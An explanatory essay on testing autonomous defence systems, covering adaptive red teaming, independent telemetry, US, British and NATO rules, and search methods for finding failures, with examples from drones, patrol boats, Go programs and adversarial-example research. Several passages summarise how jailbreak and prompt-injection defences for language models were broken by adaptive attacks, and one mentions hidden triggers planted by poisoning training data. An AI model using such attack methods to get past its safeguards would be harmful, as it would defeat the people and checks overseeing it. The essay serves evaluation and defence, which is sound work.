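# Adaptive red teaming and independent telemetry in the testing of autonomous defence systems

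## What does it mean to test an autonomous defence system?

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out how equipment behaves and judge whether that is good enough. Testing gathers data under stated conditions, and evaluation compares those data with criteria, preferably set before the first trial. Most of the usual procedures were developed for machines with a trained person at the controls.

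An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal without continuous human control. It may be a drone, a ground vehicle, a vessel, or a software agent. Anyone who tests one for military use has to consider that an enemy will study the system and change tactics to defeat it, a problem that makers of warehouse robots mostly don't have. Two practices can improve the evidence about how the system would perform against such an enemy. Adaptive red teaming adds an opponent to the test who learns about the system and changes the attack accordingly. Independent telemetry is a record of the test from instruments that neither the system nor its developer controls. Both add to a much older testing process that has its own stages and offices.

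### A drone from first flight to fielding

Suppose an army wants a small unarmed drone that flies to a patch of countryside, finds military vehicles there and follows one of them, reporting that vehicle's position to an infantry company. The drone has a camera, a satellite navigation receiver and two main pieces of software, a detector and a planner. The detector is a neural network, a program that engineers trained on labelled photographs until it could pick out vehicles. The planner works out where to fly next.

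The programme manager, the official who runs the purchase, begins with requirements. "Find vehicles" is too vague to test, because almost any result would satisfy it, but a trial could show that a system fails to "report nine in ten lorries within two kilometres in daylight, with at most one false report an hour". The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists vague, inconsistent and untestable requirements among the common difficulties with autonomy. It also notes that developmental testers have often had little part in writing requirements for traditional systems. For an autonomous system, they need to be involved early, because the contractor has to design in whatever they will later use to examine it.

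Developmental testing comes next, to find faults while engineers can still fix them. The contractor runs the detector on stored images, flies the whole system in simulation, then flies it over a test range with a safety pilot holding a radio override. Government testers repeat some of these tests and add their own. Suppose they find that the detector mistakes shipping containers for lorries when the sun is low. The contractor collects more pictures of containers and retrains the network, and both teams repeat the flights. Strictly, the flights before and after the retraining tested two different drones, so testers define the system under test as the exact hardware, software, model version and stored memory that they examined.

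In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions to learn whether they can do their mission with it. The soldiers are tired, the radio net is crowded, and nobody from the contractor is there to restart the software. An operational test agency, which belongs to the armed service but not to the programme manager's office, plans and runs the trials. It then reports on effectiveness (whether the company finds the vehicles it needs to find), suitability (whether soldiers can keep the drone charged, repaired and correctly set up) and survivability under attack. In the United States, a Pentagon official called the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes and of any others under that office's oversight.

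Finally, a senior official, called the milestone decision authority in American acquisition rules, decides whether to field the drone, or put it into real use. Ideally, the official has an assurance case, a structured argument that links the test evidence to a claim about the fielded system. The claim should be limited to what testers call the operating envelope, the declared missions, environments and threats for which the army intends to trust the drone. The test flights may support only a modest envelope, such as "follows lorries over open farmland by day, against an enemy without jammers".

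The 2025 guidebook urges testers to let the stages overlap and to keep testing after fielding, because the software will keep changing. A new version of the detector released six months into service is a new system under test, and someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies to it.

### What changes without an operator

The pilot of a remotely piloted drone can correct for many faults. If the picture freezes, the pilot can climb and wait, and if the map is wrong, the pilot can follow the road. Testers measure the drone and the pilot together, and they can assume a good deal about the pilot, who is licensed and has common sense. Without a pilot, software has to make all of these corrections, so each one has to be tested. The Department of Defense adds in its guidebook that responsibility for safety also moves from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester.

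Engineers can recover a little of what the pilot provided through runtime assurance, in which a simple, separately checked monitor takes over when the autonomous controller nears a safety limit. On the example drone, the monitor might force a climb whenever the drone gets too close to the ground. Such a monitor is easy to verify because it does so little. It will keep the drone from hitting a hillside, but it cannot detect that the drone is following the wrong lorry.

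Learned components add a separate difficulty because their behaviour cannot be read from the code. In conventional software, an engineer can find and read the line that handles low fuel, but the drone's detector has no such line for lorries. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights set during training, and no single weight represents wheels or a cab. A tester who knows that the drone recognises a lorry at noon and at dusk therefore has no rule for working out what it will do in fog. The tester has to infer this from the drone's behaviour in other conditions, and the inference gets weaker the more the new case differs from those tested. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for operational testers, adds that several training runs on the same data can yield different models.

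Light, weather, terrain, vehicle type, camouflage and satellite signal quality might all matter to the drone. If each of these six factors has four levels, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations, and flying each one once at three flights a day would take almost four years. There are also more than six factors, since the countryside contains hay balers, smoke, burnt-out wrecks and children on bicycles, and no requirement will list everything the drone could encounter. A human operator would cope with most of these, which is partly why older test programmes needed far fewer conditions.

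### The opponent and the record

A red team, which can be people, software or both, plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. A red team that follows a script parks the lorries where the test plan puts them, so the drone faces the same problem whatever it did the day before. An adaptive red team chooses each move based on how the system responded to earlier ones.

In a hypothetical test, the red team leaves ten lorries along a farm road on the first morning, and the drone finds nine. In the afternoon the team puts netting over them, the drone finds six, and someone notices that the four it missed were all close to buildings. The next day the team parks all ten close to buildings, and the drone finds two. Across the three sorties the drone found 17 lorries out of 30, or 57 per cent, but that figure is nearly worthless as a forecast because an enemy who had learned the same lesson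 would always hide its lorries as the red team did on the third sortie.

To know that the drone found two and not five, the testers need a record. Telemetry consists of time-stamped measurements that instruments record or transmit during a test. The drone produces its own telemetry, including position, speed, battery level, camera frames and detections, which is enough for some purposes. But if false satellite signals mislead its receiver, the drone's log will show a smooth flight to the correct place, because the log takes its positions from that receiver. Independent telemetry comes from instruments that the system under test cannot alter, that do not share its sensors, and that its developer does not control. Here that could mean a range radar tracking the drone and range-owned position loggers bolted to the lorries.

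Analysts combine these records with observers' notes and video to establish ground truth, the best available account of what happened. This account can contain errors, because loggers drift, clocks differ by a second or two, and an observer may write down the wrong lorry. Analysts still judge every other account of the test against it.

One of those other accounts is the system's self-report, which covers anything the system outputs about itself, including status messages, confidence scores, written reasoning and explanations produced afterwards. Suppose the drone transmits "tracking vehicle 3, confidence 0.94" continuously for twenty minutes. The loggers show that vehicle 3 turned off the road into a wood at minute six, and that the drone then followed a similar lorry on the same road. The sortie was a complete success according to the self-report, but ground truth shows that it failed after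 six minutes. In the field, the infantry company would have spent the remaining fourteen minutes acting on a false position.

Testers may also record the drone's internal perception, planning and decision data during the flight, which is called cognitive instrumentation. These data could show the frame at which the detector swapped one lorry for the other. For a software agent, the closest equivalent of a flight path is an action trace, the ordered record of its tool calls, its messages, the data it read and the changes it made.

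### What the American rules require

The main US document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), calls for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these must "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

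The Department of Defense already referred to adaptive adversaries in its 2012 text, but it wrote that the measures "will ensure" the result and did not mention countermeasures. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, went through the changes line by line when the new version came out, and called "provide sufficient confidence" the softer requirement (Scharre 2023). It is softer, but also more honest, since no finite number of trials can ensure anything about an opponent who has yet to act. Under the new wording on countermeasures, testers must have the opponent actually do something to the weapon, but a programme can also argue that an awkward attack was not "practicable".

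The directive's glossary does not define "adaptive adversary", so a programme could claim the term for a red team that changed its plan once between two sorties. The directive also sets no number of trials and no minimum skill for the people who play the enemy. Its definition of failure is broad, though, and includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy action as well as malfunctions and coding errors, so a loss to decoys counts as a failure. The testing section applies whatever purchasing route a programme takes, and it requires new testing of changes made after the first operational test to show that critical safety features have not got worse.

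None of this binds the example drone, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities. If the army arms the drone with a munition, the rules depend on who picks the target. If a soldier selects the lorry and the drone only homes in on it, the Department of Defense classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, and the testing rules apply. If the drone can select and engage a lorry by itself once switched on, it is an autonomous weapon system and needs senior approval twice, with some exceptions (chiefly supervised defences against incoming attacks). The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. For the second approval, before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research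 and Engineering. An approved weapon may have to repeat both reviews if the countermeasures expected from the enemy change substantially. The Deputy Secretary may waive the reviews in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the section on testing.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) points out that some weapons classed as semi-autonomous can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them in that class. Such a weapon might have the same hardware and software as one that needs approval from three senior officials. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still read the definition of an autonomous weapon as a description of drones and munitions, although software that fuses sensor feeds and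 assigns targets can select and engage in the same sense. On their reading, a program that directs a hundred simple drones would need testing as a weapon in its own right.

The department did not revise the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from that month, dates the last update to 2023, and the new one was still pending in July. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask what would limit the risk if the update sped up fielding or compressed testing. He had some grounds for asking. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* discusses the memorandum alongside a 9 January order in which the Secretary told the department to make vendors accept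 "any lawful use" of their AI models. A reissued directive would replace the 2023 wording, including the clause on adaptive adversaries.

The example drone does fall under Manual 5000.101 of December 2024, the operational testers' manual already mentioned, which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems with or without weapons. The manual's most concrete requirement is for four datasets. The contractor trains the detector on the first and tunes it on the second. The contractor and the government both receive the third, so that they can calculate the same scores. The fourth, the independent test dataset, must share no items with the other three and must include conditions unlike those in the training data. The developer never receives it, because even an honest developer who has seen the test images will tend to tune the network towards them, and the score will then no longer measure how the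 drone handles anything new.

Operational testers keep their test data hidden from the developer, but the Department of Defense expects them to obtain the developer's training data and model specifications, and to press for that access when the government writes the contract. It also wants testing to include attacks on the AI itself, including data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which feeds a finished model inputs that mislead it. A hidden test dataset is still fixed, so its images do not change in response to how well a detector performs.

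The manual has a large hole, and the department put it there openly. The procedures concentrate on supervised learning, the method of training on labelled examples that produced the drone's detector. They do not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, the family that includes large language models. The department says that it will extend the manual when test procedures for these have matured. So the detector is in. A planner that the contractor trained by trial and error in simulation is out, although it sits on the same drone and decides where the camera points. Software agents built on language models are out as well. The department's general instructions on operational testing still apply to all of these, only without the specific procedures. (Oddly, the manual does tell test planners to allow for hallucinations, a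 fault one mostly associates with the generative models that it leaves aside.)

The 2025 guidebooks are advisory. One, published in September 2025, covers autonomous systems, and a companion covers AI-enabled systems. In the first, the Department of Defense writes that "this guidebook is not a directive" and leaves organisational duties to other documents. A programme manager who ignores it breaks no rule, except where it repeats a binding instruction. Its advice goes further than the binding texts in some respects. It recommends adversarial testing, runtime assurance and cognitive instrumentation by name, and it advises testers to apply the principles of Directive 3000.09 to every autonomous system, armed or not, which would bring the example drone back into scope. It covers only systems that act physically in the world, so it too excludes purely digital agents.

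### Britain and NATO

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 and which is binding inside the ministry. It covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, so the tracking drone would come under it from the start. It relies heavily on named people who are accountable for each use of AI and on assurance throughout a system's life. This approach suits Britain because its defence safety engineers already work with safety cases, which are closely related to assurance cases.

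Each NATO government tests and fields its own weapons. The alliance does not license them, but it provides shared principles and technical standards. In 2021 the allies adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. The reliability principle, worded much like the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses over the whole life cycle. The allies' revised strategy of July 2024 added the aim of an alliance-wide network for testing and validating AI. By the Department of Defense's count in 2025, 58 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that also calls for rigorous testing. Russia, China and India were among those that had not. The declaration and the NATO principles leave each government to decide how hard the red team should try. American rules are stricter, but programmes may not follow them.

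## Why is a fixed set of tests not enough?

A fixed set of images, flights and enemy positions can show testers how often a drone fails in the kinds of situation they thought of. That may be enough for failures caused by weather and wear. But an enemy will look for situations in which the drone fails and then create them, so a drone that very rarely fails the chosen tests may still fail almost every time in the field. Researchers have repeatedly measured this gap, mostly in image recognition, language models and the board game Go, where they can test attacks inexpensively and without hurting anyone.

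### Average loss and worst-case loss

The two quantities look like this:

average loss = E[ L(s, a₀) ]

worst-case loss = E[ max L(s, a) over all a in A ]

The scenario s is the place, light, weather and traffic of one flight. L is the loss, a number for how badly the flight went, such as the share of lorries the drone missed. The enemy's behaviour is a, the behaviour that the test plan fixes in advance is a₀, and the set of all behaviours open to the enemy is A. E is the average over scenarios, weighted by how often testers expect each one, and max picks the largest loss that any behaviour in A can cause. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for image recognition, in which A contains every image that differs from the original by less than a set amount.

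The three sorties of the hypothetical lorry trial produced losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.43 and the largest is 0.8, but the true maximum may be higher because the red team tried only three moves. For most real systems, nobody can calculate the maximum exactly, and testers can only raise their estimate of it by attacking harder.

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose the drone fails in one scenario out of 10,000 and the testers fly 1,000 random ones. The chance that they see no failures is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5 per cent, so they have only a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At three flights a day, the tests would take eleven months. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, the testers would need about 30,000 flights, which would take 27 years at the same rate.

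Now suppose that all the failures happen when a lorry with a pale roof stands on wet concrete. An enemy who discovers this can paint the roofs and hose down the yard, raising the failure rate from 0.01 per cent to 100 per cent without any change to the drone. This only works if the enemy can reproduce the cause of the failure. If the one failure in 10,000 comes from a memory chip that glitches at random, knowing about it gives the enemy no advantage, and the average is the right number to use.

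Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how many attempts random testing needs to find failures in simulation. One agent, which had to keep a humanoid body on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 attempts. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single fall, a random tester would have needed more than 300,000 attempts, more than the agent made in its entire training. A search that picked out difficult starting poses typically found a fall in 33 attempts. In simulated driving, random testing needed 198 times as many attempts as the search. All the starting conditions came from the ordinary range, so a random tester could have found these failures but almost certainly wouldn't have. The search had learned from the agent's failures earlier in training, an advantage an enemy would usually lack.

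### Defences that passed their published tests

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often by changing the pixels of a picture too slightly for a person to notice. In this research, a "defence" is anything added to a model to stop such attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The usual attacks followed the gradient, a calculation that shows how to change each pixel of a picture to increase the model's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, so the usual attacks failed even though pictures that would fool the model still existed. The three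 researchers worked out substitutes for the missing gradients and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One of the remaining two defences trained the model directly against the worst-case loss. That model still classified 47 per cent of pictures correctly under attack, and the defence's published claims held up.

Other researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They got around all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, even though the designers had tested almost all of them adaptively. The designers had commonly reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without reworking it for their own. Military programmes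 could easily make the same mistake, because a red-team plan reused unchanged from last year becomes a fixed test.

Adaptive attacks can be automated to some extent, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they could not. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles an attack from reusable parts to suit each defence. On 10 of 24 defended models, it found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples than the standard set of attacks, and on the others it did about as well or better.

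The same problem recurred with language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language-model agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task as well as or instead of the user's. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences.

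Two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt let through as little as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones. A model that its developers had retrained on known attacks let through 2 per cent of the fixed set and 96 per cent of the adaptive attacks. The most resistant of the separate filters still failed 71 per cent of the time. Another defence depended on a hidden check, but keeping the check secret helped only a little. The defence failed 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing of the check and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

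Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants beat every challenge. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the contestants 100 per cent. The contestants' figure pools everyone's attempts, so it does not measure how well a single attacker would have done. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand. This was necessary because one automated attacker had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which proved nothing about the defence. Red teams therefore need a reliable record of their own successes, just as testers need a reliable record of the drone's.

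### The Go experiments

Go is a good place to check whether highly capable systems still have such weak spots. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, surrounding territory and capturing stones they completely enclose. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began, learned largely by playing against itself and is far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy. The program could feed positions into KataGo's network and see the outputs, but it could not read the network's weights, and it could make only legal moves in the games.

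When KataGo ran without its usual look-ahead search, the first attack caused it to pass too early, which ended the game while it was behind on points. The attack won 99.9 per cent of games and took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the modified program. A fixed test suite would have shown the fault as corrected at this point.

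The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and a quite different attack emerged. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then encloses the ring and captures it. With KataGo set to play well above human strength, the attacker won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched program and 97.3 per cent against the original. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of games.

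Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the attacker captured its stones. Players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

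KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding ring positions to its training. The old attacker won none of 50 games against one updated version, but after more training it won 47 per cent against the same network with more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own training on ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design caused the weakness.

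| Defence | Games lost to attacks that already existed | Games lost to attacks trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine-round arms race | Low single digits | 42% to one attacker, 81% to another |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

KataGo's search settings varied between these tests, so the columns are a better guide than small differences between the rows. The 81 per cent result fell to 4 per cent when the defender searched eight times as many positions. The attacker that scored 42 per cent faced a defender searching far more positions than that, and training this attacker took about a quarter of the computing used to train the defender.

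In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against known ones. Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to defend against once someone has explained it. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing the two designs significantly lowered the ring attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44 per cent. But that result is for an attack program that already existed, and the other defences had also looked good against existing attacks.

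A fixed test of repaired software would not check whether a different attack succeeds once the original one has stopped working. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a 576-round experiment in which AI agents attack and repair programs, and the attacker can see each repair before trying to get around it. The defender wins a round only if the repaired program still builds, works and resists the attack. The researchers also look separately at whether a different attack succeeds after the original one fails.

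Attacking a Go program is harder than attacking a drone in some ways and easier in others. The attacker has only a few hundred possible moves each turn and faces a superhuman program, but the attacker could play as many games as it liked. No enemy can fly a million sorties against a real drone, so this kind of attack needs a copy of the drone's software or a good imitation. A human attacker may need less. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. An enemy officer who has watched the drones for a month is closer to that player's position than to the attacking program's.

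### How strong should the opponent be?

There are two good objections to this argument. If the set A contains everything an enemy could conceivably do, every drone fails, because the enemy could shoot it down. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with very large computing resources and said they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break, but an army needs that measurement. Many published attacks also depend on access that no enemy is likely to have, such as the model's weights or the ability to alter pixels after they leave the camera.

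Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than the academic literature implies. Their report for the American research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, explains that such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver in the physical world, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective options. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise warns that attacks developed in academic research may fail in real situations, and that ordinary hacking of an AI system is often more practical for anyone who can get into the network.

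I find this convincing for calculated patterns on stickers, but a fixed test is still not enough, because A also includes simpler moves. The red team in the lorry example used netting and parked near buildings, which required no mathematics. The RAND report also describes training a simple image classifier, which was right 73 per cent of the time, and attacking it with different amounts of inside knowledge. Accuracy fell to 8 per cent when the attackers knew everything about the model, and to 18 per cent when they knew neither its training data nor its design. These were digital changes to small pictures, so the figures do not predict results for painted lorries, but they suggest that keeping a model's design secret may protect it less than its owners hope.

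Writing down which enemy the test assumes answers both objections. Security researchers call this description a threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false. For military use, capabilities should include time and money. A threat model for the example drone might assume an enemy battalion that wants to hide ten lorries for six hours. The battalion has recovered one crashed drone but has none of the training data. It can move, cover and paint its vehicles and jam the radio, but it cannot enter the army's network. It has two weeks to prepare and can spend what a battalion could spend locally. A red team can then try to disprove a claim such as "The drone still found seven lorries in ten against that enemy".

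I would favour the developer least when deciding how much to assume the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that the designers of a security system should assume the enemy knows how it works. The designers may keep a secret, such as an encryption key, if they can replace it easily and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A detector's weights hardly qualify once drones crash in enemy territory, where the enemy could recover the weights. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models and swapping one in after a theft. But each model would have to learn from only part of the training data, which would make it weaker. Unless data were unlimited, the scheme would generally do more harm than good.

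Nobody knows exactly what the enemy will learn about a drone, so testers can repeat the trial with red teams that know different amounts. They might give one team only what an observer on the ground could see, another a captured drone that it can run as often as it likes, and a third the full design. If the drone fails only against the third team, the army has learned which information it must protect. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, treats limiting an enemy's access as the first line of defence, partly because testing cannot rule out some attacks. For example, an enemy who has tampered with the training data can plant a hidden trigger that makes the model fail whenever it appears, and testers cannot try every possible trigger.

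The threat model also has to cover the whole system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers target the weakest link, whether or not it is AI. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on traditional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described one through the ordinary software around the model. A red team that spends its two weeks on the drone's detector may never notice an unprotected radio link. The paper recommends that AI red teams, like cyber red teams, imitate a specific adversary and agree written rules of engagement before they start.

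Fixed tests remain useful after a red-team exercise. They are inexpensive and repeatable, so they are the best way to check that a new version of the detector hasn't brought back an old fault. Each attack that the red team discovers should be added to the set. However, fixed tests cannot replace the next red team. Even if a strong adaptive trial fails to break the system, that does not prove that nobody else will.

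A programme under pressure could choose to test against a weak enemy, but even an honest threat model can go out of date quickly. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of the EU's cybersecurity rules for products, describes how AI agents have made attacks cheaper and reduced the skill they require. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, along with 18 real, previously unknown ones, at roughly $152 per task. By March 2026 an open-source agent had compromised three consumer robots, which had once required deep expertise. An army that tested its drone in 2024 against an enemy with no specialist hackers should no longer rely on that result.

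## How can software search for a system's failures?

A computer can search for a system's worst cases in simulation much faster than a red team can on a test range. A tester first defines failure precisely enough for a program to detect it, then lists what the adversary may vary and within what limits. The program picks a scenario, simulates it and scores how close the system came to failing. It uses the scores so far to choose the next scenario, and repeats until the computing budget runs out.

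The method is effective mainly because it scores each run by how narrowly the system passed. The program can use these scores to move towards conditions in which the system fails, much as the red team did after noticing which lorries the drone had missed. If each run returned only "pass" or "fail", a thousand passes would give the program no information about where to look next.

### A patrol boat and a decoy

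Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat has to shadow a suspicious motorboat for ten minutes, staying within 800 metres of it. The simulated adversary has one decoy, a float that looks like the motorboat on radar. It can choose when to release the decoy, from 0 to 300 seconds into the run, and the decoy's bearing, from 0 to 180 degrees away from the motorboat as seen from the patrol boat. The score, called the margin, is 800 metres minus the greatest distance between the two boats during the run. A negative margin is a failure.

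| Round | Release time (s) | Bearing from motorboat (°) | Greatest distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 380 | +420 |
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 450 | +350 |
| 1 | 240 | 30 | 490 | +310 |
| 1 | 240 | 120 | 710 | +90 |
| 2 | 270 | 120 | 660 | +140 |
| 2 | 210 | 120 | 740 | +60 |
| 2 | 240 | 150 | 620 | +180 |
| 2 | 240 | 90 | 780 | +20 |
| 3 | 210 | 90 | 870 | −70 |

In the first round, the program tries four widely spaced scenarios. The patrol boat passes all of them, but a late decoy at a wide angle leaves it only 90 metres to spare. The second round starts from that scenario and changes the time and the angle one at a time. An earlier release and a smaller angle each shrink the margin. The third round combines the two changes, and the patrol boat ends up 870 metres away. A tester who replays the run finds that at 210 seconds the patrol boat is rounding a buoy, with the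 motorboat off to one side. A decoy 90 degrees from the motorboat is straight ahead, in the middle of the camera's picture, and the tracker switches to it.

The search took nine runs, whereas trying every combination in steps of 10 seconds and 10 degrees would have taken 589. This example is an easy one, though, because the margin shrinks steadily as the scenarios get closer to the failure. If the tracker failed only when the decoy appeared at 20 seconds and 10 degrees, and the margin was no smaller in neighbouring scenarios, this search would have moved away from the fault. Practical search programs therefore sometimes try a scenario that looks less promising, or restart from a different one.

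### Falsification

Falsification is the search for a run that breaks a formally stated rule. Engineers write the rule in a logic with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and a standard calculation turns it into a margin. The patrol boat's distance from the motorboat, d(t), must always be at most 800 metres, so the margin is

ρ = min over all t of [ 800 − d(t) ]

For an "always" rule, the margin is the minimum over the run, because one bad moment breaks the rule; for an "eventually" rule, it is the maximum, because one good moment satisfies it. When two rules are joined by "and", the overall margin is the smaller of the two. Suppose the patrol boat must also stay at least 50 metres from the motorboat, and its closest approach is 70 metres, which leaves a margin of 20 metres. A run with 90 metres to spare on the first rule has an overall margin of 20 metres. The program looks for the scenario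 with the lowest ρ, and any run with ρ below zero shows that the system can break the rule.

Formal verification, by contrast, means trying to prove that no such run exists. A proof guarantees this only for a mathematical model of the system, and it is hard to produce when the system is large. Falsification works on large systems because it doesn't have to provide that guarantee.

In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) used falsification to test a simulated car that drives by camera alone. The paper is the only technical one that the Department of Defense recommends in its guidebook's pages on adversarial testing. The car's neural network finds vehicles and pedestrians in the picture, and a simple controller brakes or swerves if it predicts a collision. In the test, the car goes down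 a one-way street between parked cars, and a jaywalker steps out, crosses and turns back. The falsification program could change the colours and models of five vehicles, the positions of two cars, the jaywalker's speed, the colours of the jaywalker's shirt and trousers, and whether there was fog. These changes test the whole system, from the camera to the brakes, whereas much research on adversarial examples alters pixels and tests the network by itself.

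Even with speed and positions limited to four values each, there were 31.25 billion combinations. Tuncali and colleagues began with a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of settings (a white car with fog, for example) appears at least once. The array covered all 2,562 pairs in only 47 tests. The program then took the most promising test, kept its colours, models and fog, and adjusted the speed and positions by simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. After 50 runs at most, it moved on to the next most promising test.

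They wanted glancing cases, in which the car only just hits or misses something, so the program minimised the absolute value of ρ. They didn't look for the worst crash because crashes were easy to find with such a simple controller, and no driver could have avoided some of them. Over 20 trials of 200 simulations each, the covering array followed by annealing came closest to zero on average, the array followed by random testing came second, and purely random testing came last.

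That ranking comes from one street scene and one car, but two runs show why a margin is useful. In a test from the covering array, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the simulated car swerved in time. A pass-or-fail test would have counted this as a success. The program kept the same colours, varied the speed and positions, and found a run in which the missed detection caused a rear-end collision.

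The jaywalker is an imperfect model of an enemy because he never reacts to the car. The program sets everything before each run and adapts only between runs.

### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

In adaptive stress testing the adversary makes a new choice at every time step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat it as a decision-maker that earns rewards. Its choices, called disturbances, can be anything uncertain in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. The aim is to find the likeliest path to a failure, because some failure is nearly always possible. No car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment, so an engineer learns little from that crash. The reward is

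R(s, x) = R_E, if the run ends in a failure

R(s, x) = −d, if the run ends without a failure

R(s, x) = log p(x | s), at every earlier step

Here, s is the state of the simulation, x is the disturbance, and p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in that state. R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the most likely one receives the highest total reward.

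Suppose R_E, the bonus for finding a failure, is 1,000. The patrol boat could lose the motorboat after two freak waves, each with a probability of 0.01, for a combined probability of 0.0001. It could also lose it after four ordinary waves at awkward moments, each with a probability of 0.2, for a combined probability of 0.0016. The total rewards are about 990.8 and 993.6, so the adversary favours the ordinary waves. A run that ends two metres short of failure earns −2 at best. R_E has to be large because, without it, that near miss would have scored higher than both failures.

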